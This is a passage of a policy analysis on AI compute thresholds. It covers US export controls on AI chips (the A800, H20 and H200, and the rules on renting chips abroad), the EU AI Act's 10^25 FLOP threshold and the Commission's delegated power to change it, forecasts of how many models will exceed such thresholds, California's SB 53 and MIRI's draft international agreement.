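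Baker McKenzie explains that the density test was meant to stop buyers from using many small chips in place of one restricted chip. Under a limit of 4,800 TPP alone, a company could buy three chips with 1,600 TPP each. With the density test, each of those chips would need more than 500 square millimetres of silicon to keep its density below 3.2 (1,600 / 500) and stay out of both categories.

The density threshold of 5.92 also seems to come from the 4,800 TPP limit, applied to a full-sized chip. A chip with both values has an area of about 811 square millimetres, close to the largest die that factories can print in one piece. A smaller chip with the same density uses equally advanced technology on less silicon.

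A designer can lower a chip's performance density by disabling part of a large die, because the unused silicon still counts towards the area. The H20, which Nvidia developed for China after the 2023 rule, appears to be an H100 design with most of its processing capacity switched off. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 32 points below the 2,400 limit, and its performance density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 at which the rule would have covered a chip with its TPP.

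To keep ordinary consumer products out of the rule, the Bureau exempted chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres and have less than 4,800 TPP. Exporters could send faster gaming chips, and data-centre chips in the lower category, to China after notifying the Bureau, which would tell them by the 25th day whether it objected. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chip exceeded 4,800 TPP, so the company made a slightly slower version for the Chinese market.

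The 2023 rule also required licences for exports to many countries from which companies might send chips on to China, although officials would normally approve exports to most of them. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement for its data-centre chips applied immediately. The Bureau of Industry and Security later issued another interim final rule to revise and clarify the 2023 changes.

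### High-bandwidth memory and the letters on the H20

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside a processor to supply it with data quickly. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added a paragraph to the entry for AI chips, covering memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the stack. This threshold was low enough to include every type then in production. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the rule took effect on 2 December, with some compliance dates delayed until the end of the month.

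This restriction mainly targeted Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which needed foreign memory for their own processors. It did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20.

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but it reads its memory faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with about 3,350. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. TPP and density were chosen with training in mind, so they underestimated the H20's usefulness for running AI models for customers.

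On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, chip-to-chip bandwidth, or a combination of the two. AMD needed a licence for its comparable MI308. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to use.

The letter set a technical trigger that was not on the published list. Other companies learned of it only because Nvidia had to tell its investors. Those companies could not comment on the wording, which an interim final rule would have allowed.

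The government reversed its position three months later. In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences for the H20, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold few of them.

### From the H20 to the H200

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same processing speed, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) more than six times that of the H20, a chip his administration had stopped Nvidia from selling to China in April.

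The Bureau put the policy into a final rule published on 15 January 2026. The rule left the limits in the control list unchanged but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with less than 21,000 TPP and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau had made the same kind of change for large drones in 2021. AMD's MI325X falls just below both thresholds, at about 20,900 TPP and 6,000 gigabytes per second. Officials appear to have chosen these thresholds to fit existing chips, unlike in 2022, when Nvidia designed chips to comply with the limits.

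Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for these shipments. Exports must not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States. Buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The chips have to enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, which allows the US government to charge a 25% tariff on them.

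Deliveries of the H200 to China lagged behind American approval. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of the chip to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was delaying deliveries by requiring its own case-by-case import licences, and the first chips licensed this way reached ByteDance and Tencent in August (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

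The American review of buyers has also drawn criticism. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* summarises New York Times findings that one approved buyer, New Matrix, had an apparently empty office near Beijing and owners with ties to a restricted investment firm. A limit on TPP cannot settle such cases, because they depend on who will use the chip.

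Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion in sales would account for only 96,000 chips, so either Nvidia recorded most of the stock as sales in another period or the reported number was too high.

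Case-by-case review appears to remain in force, so the H200 can legally be sold to China with a licence, but Nvidia is not currently shipping any there. The United States never extended the policy to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published its most ambitious revision, the AI Diffusion rule, which was never put into practice. This interim final rule extended chip licensing to the whole world, with easier terms for close allies. For most other countries, it set quotas measured in total processing performance (TPP). Each country could receive 790 million TPP in total through 2027, equivalent to about 49,900 H100s, not counting chips allowed under separate exceptions. A buyer could also receive up to 26.9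 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without an individual licence.

The rule also created the first American export control on model weights, which are a trained model's parameters. The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. It exempted weights published for anyone to download.

Analysts at the time described a further exemption for closed models (those whose weights are unpublished) less powerful than the best open-weight model. This would raise the effective threshold without a new rule whenever somebody released a better open-weight model. For example, if a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP became the most powerful open-weight model, a weaker closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would no longer need a licence.

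The exemption follows the same reasoning as Wassenaar's practice of releasing goods that buyers can easily get elsewhere. But it would let any developer, including a Chinese one, relax an American control by publishing a sufficiently powerful model. Officials would also have to decide what "powerful" meant, because a model trained with less compute may perform better in tests. The exemption would keep the rule from restricting models that had become ordinary, but it would not extend the rule to dangerous models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

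Companies were due to begin complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, after objections from industry and foreign governments, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It did not formally remove the text until 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that for those eighteen months companies did not know whether parts of the rule that restated earlier guidance were still valid.

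The repeal removed the control on model weights, several licence exceptions and a scheme for approved data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Bureau kept the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips and one exception for chip manufacturing.

### The limit on renting chips abroad

The rule that ended the Diffusion rule also addressed a gap in the chip limits. Since October 2023, companies had needed a licence to send restricted chips to third countries for a business headquartered in China. But the requirement did not state whether a Chinese company could rent time on someone else's chips in Malaysia or Singapore. Many companies thought this was allowed, and several countries in Southeast Asia became leading importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

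Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP. That is the equivalent of about 758 H100 chips. At their peak rate, these chips would perform roughly 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second, or 10^25 operations in about five months, although real training runs are slower. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share their computing work. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

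The control also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to such customers. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Bureau can also impose the licence requirement on other exports by informing a company that those exports pose an unacceptable risk, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

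The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting conditions. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

The 2026 interim final rule tightens a January 2025 rule for chip factories, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under the 2025 rule, a factory must presume that certain advanced chips fall into the stricter category unless it can show otherwise, so it can no longer simply accept an unknown designer's claim that a chip is below the limits. The 2026 changes give factories fewer ways to overcome this presumption, depending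 on where the designer or its parent company is based.

The November rule was unusual in who wrote it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement within the government. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned days earlier. The scandal may have affected the timing, but lawyers had been expecting a rule on remote access for some time.

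Its legal basis is also open to challenge. The Bureau had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export regulations, and had supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access. It now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited renting restricted chips to Chinese companies. This reinterpretation applies retroactively, so data centres that followed the earlier advice may have broken the law as the Bureau now reads it.

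The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for chips. China's Commerce Ministry promised unspecified countermeasures.

### What Chinese companies bought between revisions

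Chinese companies bought heavily while each version of the limits was in force. In August 2023, press reports said that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had placed orders worth $5 billion, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. Those A800s would have had as much total processing performance (TPP) as 31,500 H100s. The October rule did not affect chips already delivered, but it blocked delivery of the A800s and H800s that the companies had ordered for 2024.

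Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter when the April 2025 letter arrived, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. Chinese companies expected a restriction on high-bandwidth memory and stockpiled it from Samsung in 2024, months before the December rule. Keeping the rule's text secret until its release did not prevent the stockpiling, because the press had already reported the government's intentions.

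These chips were good enough to train leading models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, estimated with the 6 × N × D formula and counting only the parameters active for each token. The 2022 limit did make training harder, because DeepSeek's engineers had to write special software to cope with the slower connections between chips.

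Sales figures alone cannot show how much the limits slowed Chinese developers, because without the limits the same companies could have bought H100s. The figures also exclude chips that smugglers brought into China or that Chinese companies rented abroad.

### How the Netherlands and Japan responded

At first, the United States did not need other governments to adopt its TPP limits, because American companies designed the leading chips. Limits on chip-making equipment depended more on other governments, because the Dutch company ASML leads the market for lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and Japanese companies make many of the other tools.

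After negotiations with Washington, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment on 23 July 2023, and the Netherlands restricted exports of some of ASML's advanced machines from 1 September. These measures came roughly nine and eleven months after the American rule. Neither government named China as the target, and each continued to make its own licensing decisions.

The October 2023 American rules extended United States jurisdiction to some older ASML machines that the Dutch list did not cover. In September 2024 the Netherlands regained control over licensing these machines by adding them to its own list, under restrictions close to the American ones. In April 2025 it added more measuring and inspection equipment.

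The Bureau had also intended to make the chip limits multilateral. It promised in 2022 to replace them if an export control regime adopted its own limits, and in 2023 it planned to submit them to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia's membership made agreement there unlikely. The EU's separate control on fast chips took effect three years after the first American limit.

### Speed and its costs

A single agency can write a rule in a few months, but the United States took much longer to close most of the gaps in its chip limits. The table measures the delay from when each chip or practice became publicly known, or from the rule that left the gap.

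| Gap in the limits | Known or left open from | American response | Approximate delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | October 2023 rule | 11 |
| H800 | March 2023 | October 2023 rule | 7 |
| H20 | November 2023 | April 2025 letter | 17 |
| Renting chips abroad | October 2023 | November 2026 rule | 37 |

The first revision took about as long as a yearly Wassenaar review, although a Wassenaar decision would have needed months more to reach national law. Officials could have stopped the A800 by letter in November 2022 but did not. Part of the delay therefore came from deciding what to restrict, which a faster procedure cannot shorten.

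A published threshold lets exporters work out from a data sheet whether they need a licence, but it also lets designers build chips that fall just below it. The revisions forced designers to sacrifice more performance to stay within the limits. The A800 kept all of the A100's processing speed, whereas the H20 was 85% slower than the H100. A vaguer test, such as whether a chip is useful for advanced AI, would be harder to design around, but companies would have to ask officials about many more products.

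The United States restricted the H20 by letter, which avoided giving chip designers advance notice of a new limit. An administration can also easily reverse a decision that it never had to justify in public. The United States allowed H20 sales to China for over a year, stopped them in April 2025, agreed to license them again in July, and offered a much faster chip in December. This gave Chinese buyers reason to order as much as they could whenever sales were legal, and to invest in domestic chips in case they were not.

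China has no obligation to respect these limits. It can make faster chips itself, and it can refuse the ones Washington allows it to buy, as it largely did with the H200. American rules can restrict the supply of chips but not what Chinese developers do with chips already in China.

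## The EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold and the Commission's power to change it

The EU AI Act regulates the models that AI developers train, whereas American chip limits restrict what they can buy. The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The European Commission can change that threshold by delegated act, without new legislation. France asked it to do so in January 2025, but the threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026.

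### What crossing the threshold triggers

Any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A company whose model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its most advanced capabilities could cause harm on a large scale, has further duties. According to the news site Arab48 (2026), in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, it must test the model, including by organising attempts to find its weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattacks. Releasing the model under an open licence does not remove these duties.

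The rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including with fines. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act treats training compute as evidence of these capabilities and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The resulting duties can therefore apply before any regulator has tested the model.

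The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Because developers can estimate compute in advance, the two weeks may start before training begins.

When it notifies the Commission, the company may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It might show, for example, that a long training run on narrow data had produced a model far weaker than the leading ones. The company has to prove this, and the model keeps its classification if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient. Compute only loosely predicts capability, so a rule without this exception would require extra safeguards for some models that do not need them.

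### Which computation counts

The threshold applies to cumulative compute. According to recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this includes pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. A developer that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP for its main training run and 3 × 10^24 to generate training data would cross the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^25.

The Commission issued guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) describes them as partly an answer to companies' complaints about the burden of the Act. A developer may estimate compute from the model's design, using the 6 × N × D formula, or from the hardware:

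C = n × t × p × u

Here n is the number of chips, t is the training time in seconds, p is each chip's peak operations per second, and u is the average share of that peak the chips achieve. If 10,000 H100 chips run for 30 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit rate, C is 10,000 × 2,592,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4, or about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP.

The guidelines also set thresholds that are not in the Act. A model with broadly useful abilities counts as general-purpose from 10^23 FLOP, as Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* explains. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Digital Magazin cites an Austrian regulator's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, so a modification of that model would have to use more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to cross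 this threshold.

The Commission can rewrite its guidelines without giving the Parliament or the Council a chance to object. It could move models above or below the threshold by changing which computation counts, while keeping the number at 10^25 FLOP, much as the United States changed what the missile threshold covered by reinterpreting it. However, the guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means.

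### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also classify a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing a systemic risk. It may do so on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the EU AI Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's number of parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. The Commission presumes that a model has a wide reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

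This power is meant for models like DeepSeek's V3, whose main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. That run alone would not trigger the presumption, but the Commission could designate such a model if it found its capabilities equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The provider could ask for a reassessment after six months, but would need new reasons.

Finding these models is harder than designating them. A company must also notify the Commission if a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but Article 51 specifies no benchmark or score that would prove it has them, so the company can easily conclude that it has nothing to report.

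The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It does not appear to have announced any designation. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk because of its training compute, without a Commission decision, but press coverage sometimes suggests that the Commission has already made many individual decisions. Reuters wrote in 2025 of models that the Commission "has determined have systemic risks", and the website Tech Jacks Solutions referred in 2026 to 12 models "now presumed to pose systemic risk".

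In October 2026 the Commission was reviewing safety information it had requested in late August from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It did not name the companies, and Arab48 notes that such a request does not establish a violation.

### How the Commission can change the number

Article 51(3) states that the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary", so that they reflect the state of the art. The procedure, set out mainly in the EU AI Act's *Article 97*, has five steps:

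1. The Commission decides that a change is necessary and drafts it.
2. It consults experts chosen by the member states. The Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time as these experts.
3. It adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council.
4. Either institution may object within three months, and either may extend this period by another three. They can only accept or reject the act, not rewrite it.
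5. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen early if both confirm that they will not object.

The Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments, so a single country cannot block a change, whereas in the Wassenaar Arrangement it could. The objection period is a month longer than for the EU's dual-use list. If either institution extends it to six months, the compute used in the largest training runs will more than double in that time at the recent growth rate of fivefold a year.

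The Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends, by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the period ends. Either institution can revoke the power at any time, but delegated acts already in force remain valid.

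Because the Commission "shall" act "when necessary", it has a duty to act but also judges whether that duty has arisen. The article sets no deadline for making that judgment. A government or company that wanted to force a change through the courts would have to show that leaving the threshold at 10^25 FLOP was outside the Commission's discretion.

The Commission may also use its delegated power to supplement the benchmarks and indicators used to judge capability. For instance, it could name a set of tests and a score that would mark a model as having high-impact capabilities regardless of its compute. It can update the criteria in Annex XIII under a separate power. Removing the compute presumption would probably require legislation, because delegated acts can change only non-essential parts of a law.

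The Commission can raise or lower the threshold. Article 51(3) gives two examples of developments that might justify a change, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it.

The Act's definitions also do not settle which way the threshold should move. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests that the threshold should rise as those models improve. But it defines systemic risk partly by possible harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and the release of a stronger model does not reduce the harm an existing model could cause.

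### What the 2026 amendments left alone

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the regulation did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models.

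The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the 10^25 threshold, the notification procedure and Annex XIII unchanged. It replaces three paragraphs of Article 97, mostly to add two delegated powers on other subjects, which run for five years from July 2026. The power over the compute threshold keeps its original dates and its three-month objection period.

The Commission had proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, so the EU took a little over eight months to amend the statute itself. By then the French request for a new threshold, which needed no legislation, was 18 months old. The objection period cannot explain that delay, because it starts only once the Commission has adopted an act.

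### How many models will exceed 10^25 FLOP

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would cross fixed compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes models that meet any of several criteria, such as being highly cited, widely used or expensive to train. They fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because recent entries were incomplete.

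Their method starts with all the compute available for AI and works down to individual models:

1. Total compute for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. Training runs for released models take 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
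3. The largest training run of the year takes a share of the training compute that usually falls between 5% and 50%.
4. Past data suggest that each tenfold increase in model size brings roughly a tenfold increase in the compute spent on models of that size. About 90% of training compute therefore goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

The computer then fills each size range with randomly drawn models until it has used up the compute for that range. Kumar and Manning ran this simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives their median results, with 90% ranges in brackets. The third column is each year's median total subtracted from the next year's.

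| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP at year's end | New models above 10^25 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 22 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 32 | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 40 | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 48 | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023 and found that every actual count fell within their 90% ranges. This is weaker evidence for the forecast than they believe, because the data they used to build the model included those four years. The ranges also do not account for AI models missing from the database, which would make the true number higher.

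Not all of these models will fall under the EU AI Act. Some are available only outside the EU, and image or video generators may not count as general-purpose. But the forecast leaves out companies that may become providers themselves by heavily modifying an existing model.

The actual number of models above 10^25 FLOP is also uncertain. Kumar and Manning cite Epoch AI's own totals of 24 at the end of 2024 and 30 in April 2025. Later second-hand reports conflict. Tech Jacks Solutions gave Epoch AI's count for April 2026 as 12. Its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) then puts the May count at more than 30 and describes the change as more than a doubling.

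The total cannot have fallen from 30 to 12 in a year, because the database is cumulative. The figure of 12 may cover only a subset of the models, or it may be a mistake. If the May figure was only a little above 30, growth had been slower than Kumar and Manning expected, since even the low end of their range for the end of 2025 was 32. But many developers no longer publish their training compute, so a count of known models probably misses some.

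### Tying the threshold to the largest training run

The last column of the table describes what Kumar and Manning call a frontier-connected threshold. It covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, and the number of new models it catches stays at about 14 to 16 a year. A rough calculation shows why. Let T be all the compute used for training in a year, s the largest run's share of it, and a the average size of the covered models as a fraction of the largest. The number of covered models is then about:

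N = 0.9T / (a × s × T) = 0.9 / (a × s)

T cancels out, so N does not grow when the industry spends more on training. N is about 14 if s is 0.16, the middle of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale, and a is 0.39, the average if model sizes are spread evenly on that scale. N would rise if more companies trained models close to the largest size, because each company would then have a smaller share.

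To see the difference between the two kinds of threshold, suppose a company trains one model a year with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, while the largest training run in the industry starts at 10^26 FLOP and grows fivefold a year.

| Year | Largest run | Relative threshold (a tenth of the largest run) | Covered by a fixed threshold of 10^25 | Covered by the relative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
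| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | Yes | No |

The relative threshold stops covering the company after a year, although its models keep improving. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, its model in year 2 can do what would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in year 0, almost three times the largest training run when the rule began. A relative threshold therefore suits a regulator that wants to watch the leading laboratories, but it protects poorly against a particular dangerous capability.

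A threshold based on the largest model also makes a company's duties depend on its competitors. A developer planning a training run may not know how large the biggest one is, since laboratories often keep this secret, and one exceptionally large run would raise the threshold and exempt many other models at once. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the threshold for three months at a time, based on the largest model at the start of each period. This would give some certainty, but large training runs can last longer than three months, so the threshold might change before a model was finished.

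### The dispute over raising the threshold

France wanted the Commission to update the threshold, criteria and indicators by 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported this in January in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, based on a French government document obtained by MLex, a regulatory news service.

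*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that by July, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on domestic companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned of severe risks from AI, also supported revising the threshold, along with a mechanism for rebutting a classification. The Act already lets companies contest the presumption, so the experts presumably wanted a clearer or easier way to do so.

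The Commission intended to brief member states on 18 September 2025 about its plan to update the threshold. It preferred to keep the update separate from its wider simplification of digital law, which became the Omnibus. This made sense because the Commission already had the power to change the threshold, and including the change in the Omnibus would have given the Parliament and the Council a chance to reopen the rest of the rules on general-purpose models.

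The Commission did not use its power to change the threshold, however. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months.

The Commission's research arm, the Joint Research Centre, has published six reports that bear on how the Act regulates general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep up with new developments and pointed to the scientific panel's recommendations. But the Commission does not appear to have proposed a delegated act on the threshold.

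### Workload, certainty and efficient models

A higher threshold would reduce the Commission's workload for a while. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 77 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, but only 24 will exceed 10^26. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore remove about 53 models, more than two-thirds of the total, from the presumption. By the end of 2028, however, 81 models would exceed the higher threshold, about as many as would exceed the current one two years earlier, and the Commission would need another delegated act.

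A higher threshold would benefit smaller developers more than the Commission. A company whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP in 2026 may be well behind the leading laboratories but has the same kinds of duties. With a higher threshold, it could train such a model without preparing evidence to rebut the presumption or waiting for the Commission to decide whether to accept it. This benefit to smaller developers is a stronger reason to raise the threshold than its age alone, because a model that was dangerous in 2023 is still dangerous if more companies can train it.

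Raising the threshold would also leave the Commission with less information. The developers of the 53 models would no longer have to notify it on the basis of compute, and some of those models may be highly capable. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) argued that more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, were already undermining compute thresholds. It also described the Commission as under-resourced, and a higher threshold would require the Commission to find and assess more models one by one.

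Lowering the threshold would not solve this problem. To catch a model as efficient as DeepSeek's V3 by compute alone, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would also cover many weaker models trained with less efficient methods. The developers of those models would have to notify the Commission and could then try to rebut the presumption, which would occupy the staff needed to examine the more capable models.

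The Commission would make better use of its delegated power by raising the threshold and naming capability tests in the same act. The higher threshold would no longer cover large but unremarkable models, and the tests would give developers of smaller models a clear reason to notify the Commission. Developers would lose some legal certainty, because they learn a model's test scores only after training. Benchmarks also go out of date, sometimes faster than compute thresholds, so the Commission would have to revise them often.

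The Omnibus may help with the workload because it added a requirement to the Act that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, have adequate resources. But the requirement is subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee a particular number of staff.

### California's yearly review

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 with a threshold of 10^26 operations. It reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This test spares small companies without raising the compute threshold, which addresses part of the French and German concern. The European Commission probably could not add such a test by delegated act, because it would change both the measure of capability and which companies the law covers.

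SB 53 also requires a regular review, which the EU procedure lacks. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit the technology. It has to consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them. The department then sends its recommendations to the state legislature, which would have to pass a new law to change a definition.

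California will have a public assessment every year, but its compute threshold could stay out of date if legislators ignore the advice or cannot agree. The Commission can change the EU threshold without waiting for a new law, but it can also put off the decision without publishing reasons. A yearly assessment like California's would make the Commission state each year whether it considered a change "necessary", and governments and companies could challenge its reasoning. The Commission would still not be obliged to move the threshold.

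## Proposals to let an international AI body revise thresholds itself

The European Commission can change its compute threshold without new legislation but has not done so. Some researchers and campaigners want an international body to have a similar power over a much stricter rule, a worldwide ban on large training runs. Their draft agreements have no legal force, so the revision procedures are untested, but applying the wording to a hypothetical case shows where disputes would arise.

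The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, an institute that advocates a halt to superintelligence. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades.

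### Three compute thresholds and a limit on chips

The draft sets three compute thresholds:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP in a post-training run, meaning further training of a model after its first large training stage. Any training of a model built before the agreement counts as post-training.
- Governments must report any planned run above 10^22 FLOP and disclose its code and data. The run can start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved it in writing.

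These limits are low. MIRI estimates in its post on the thresholds that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, and that some near-frontier models in 2025 had used four or five times as much compute. It calls the limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to produce superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins. MIRI chose a low number partly because it expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, and the models that developers could train with 10^24 FLOP would keep improving during that time.

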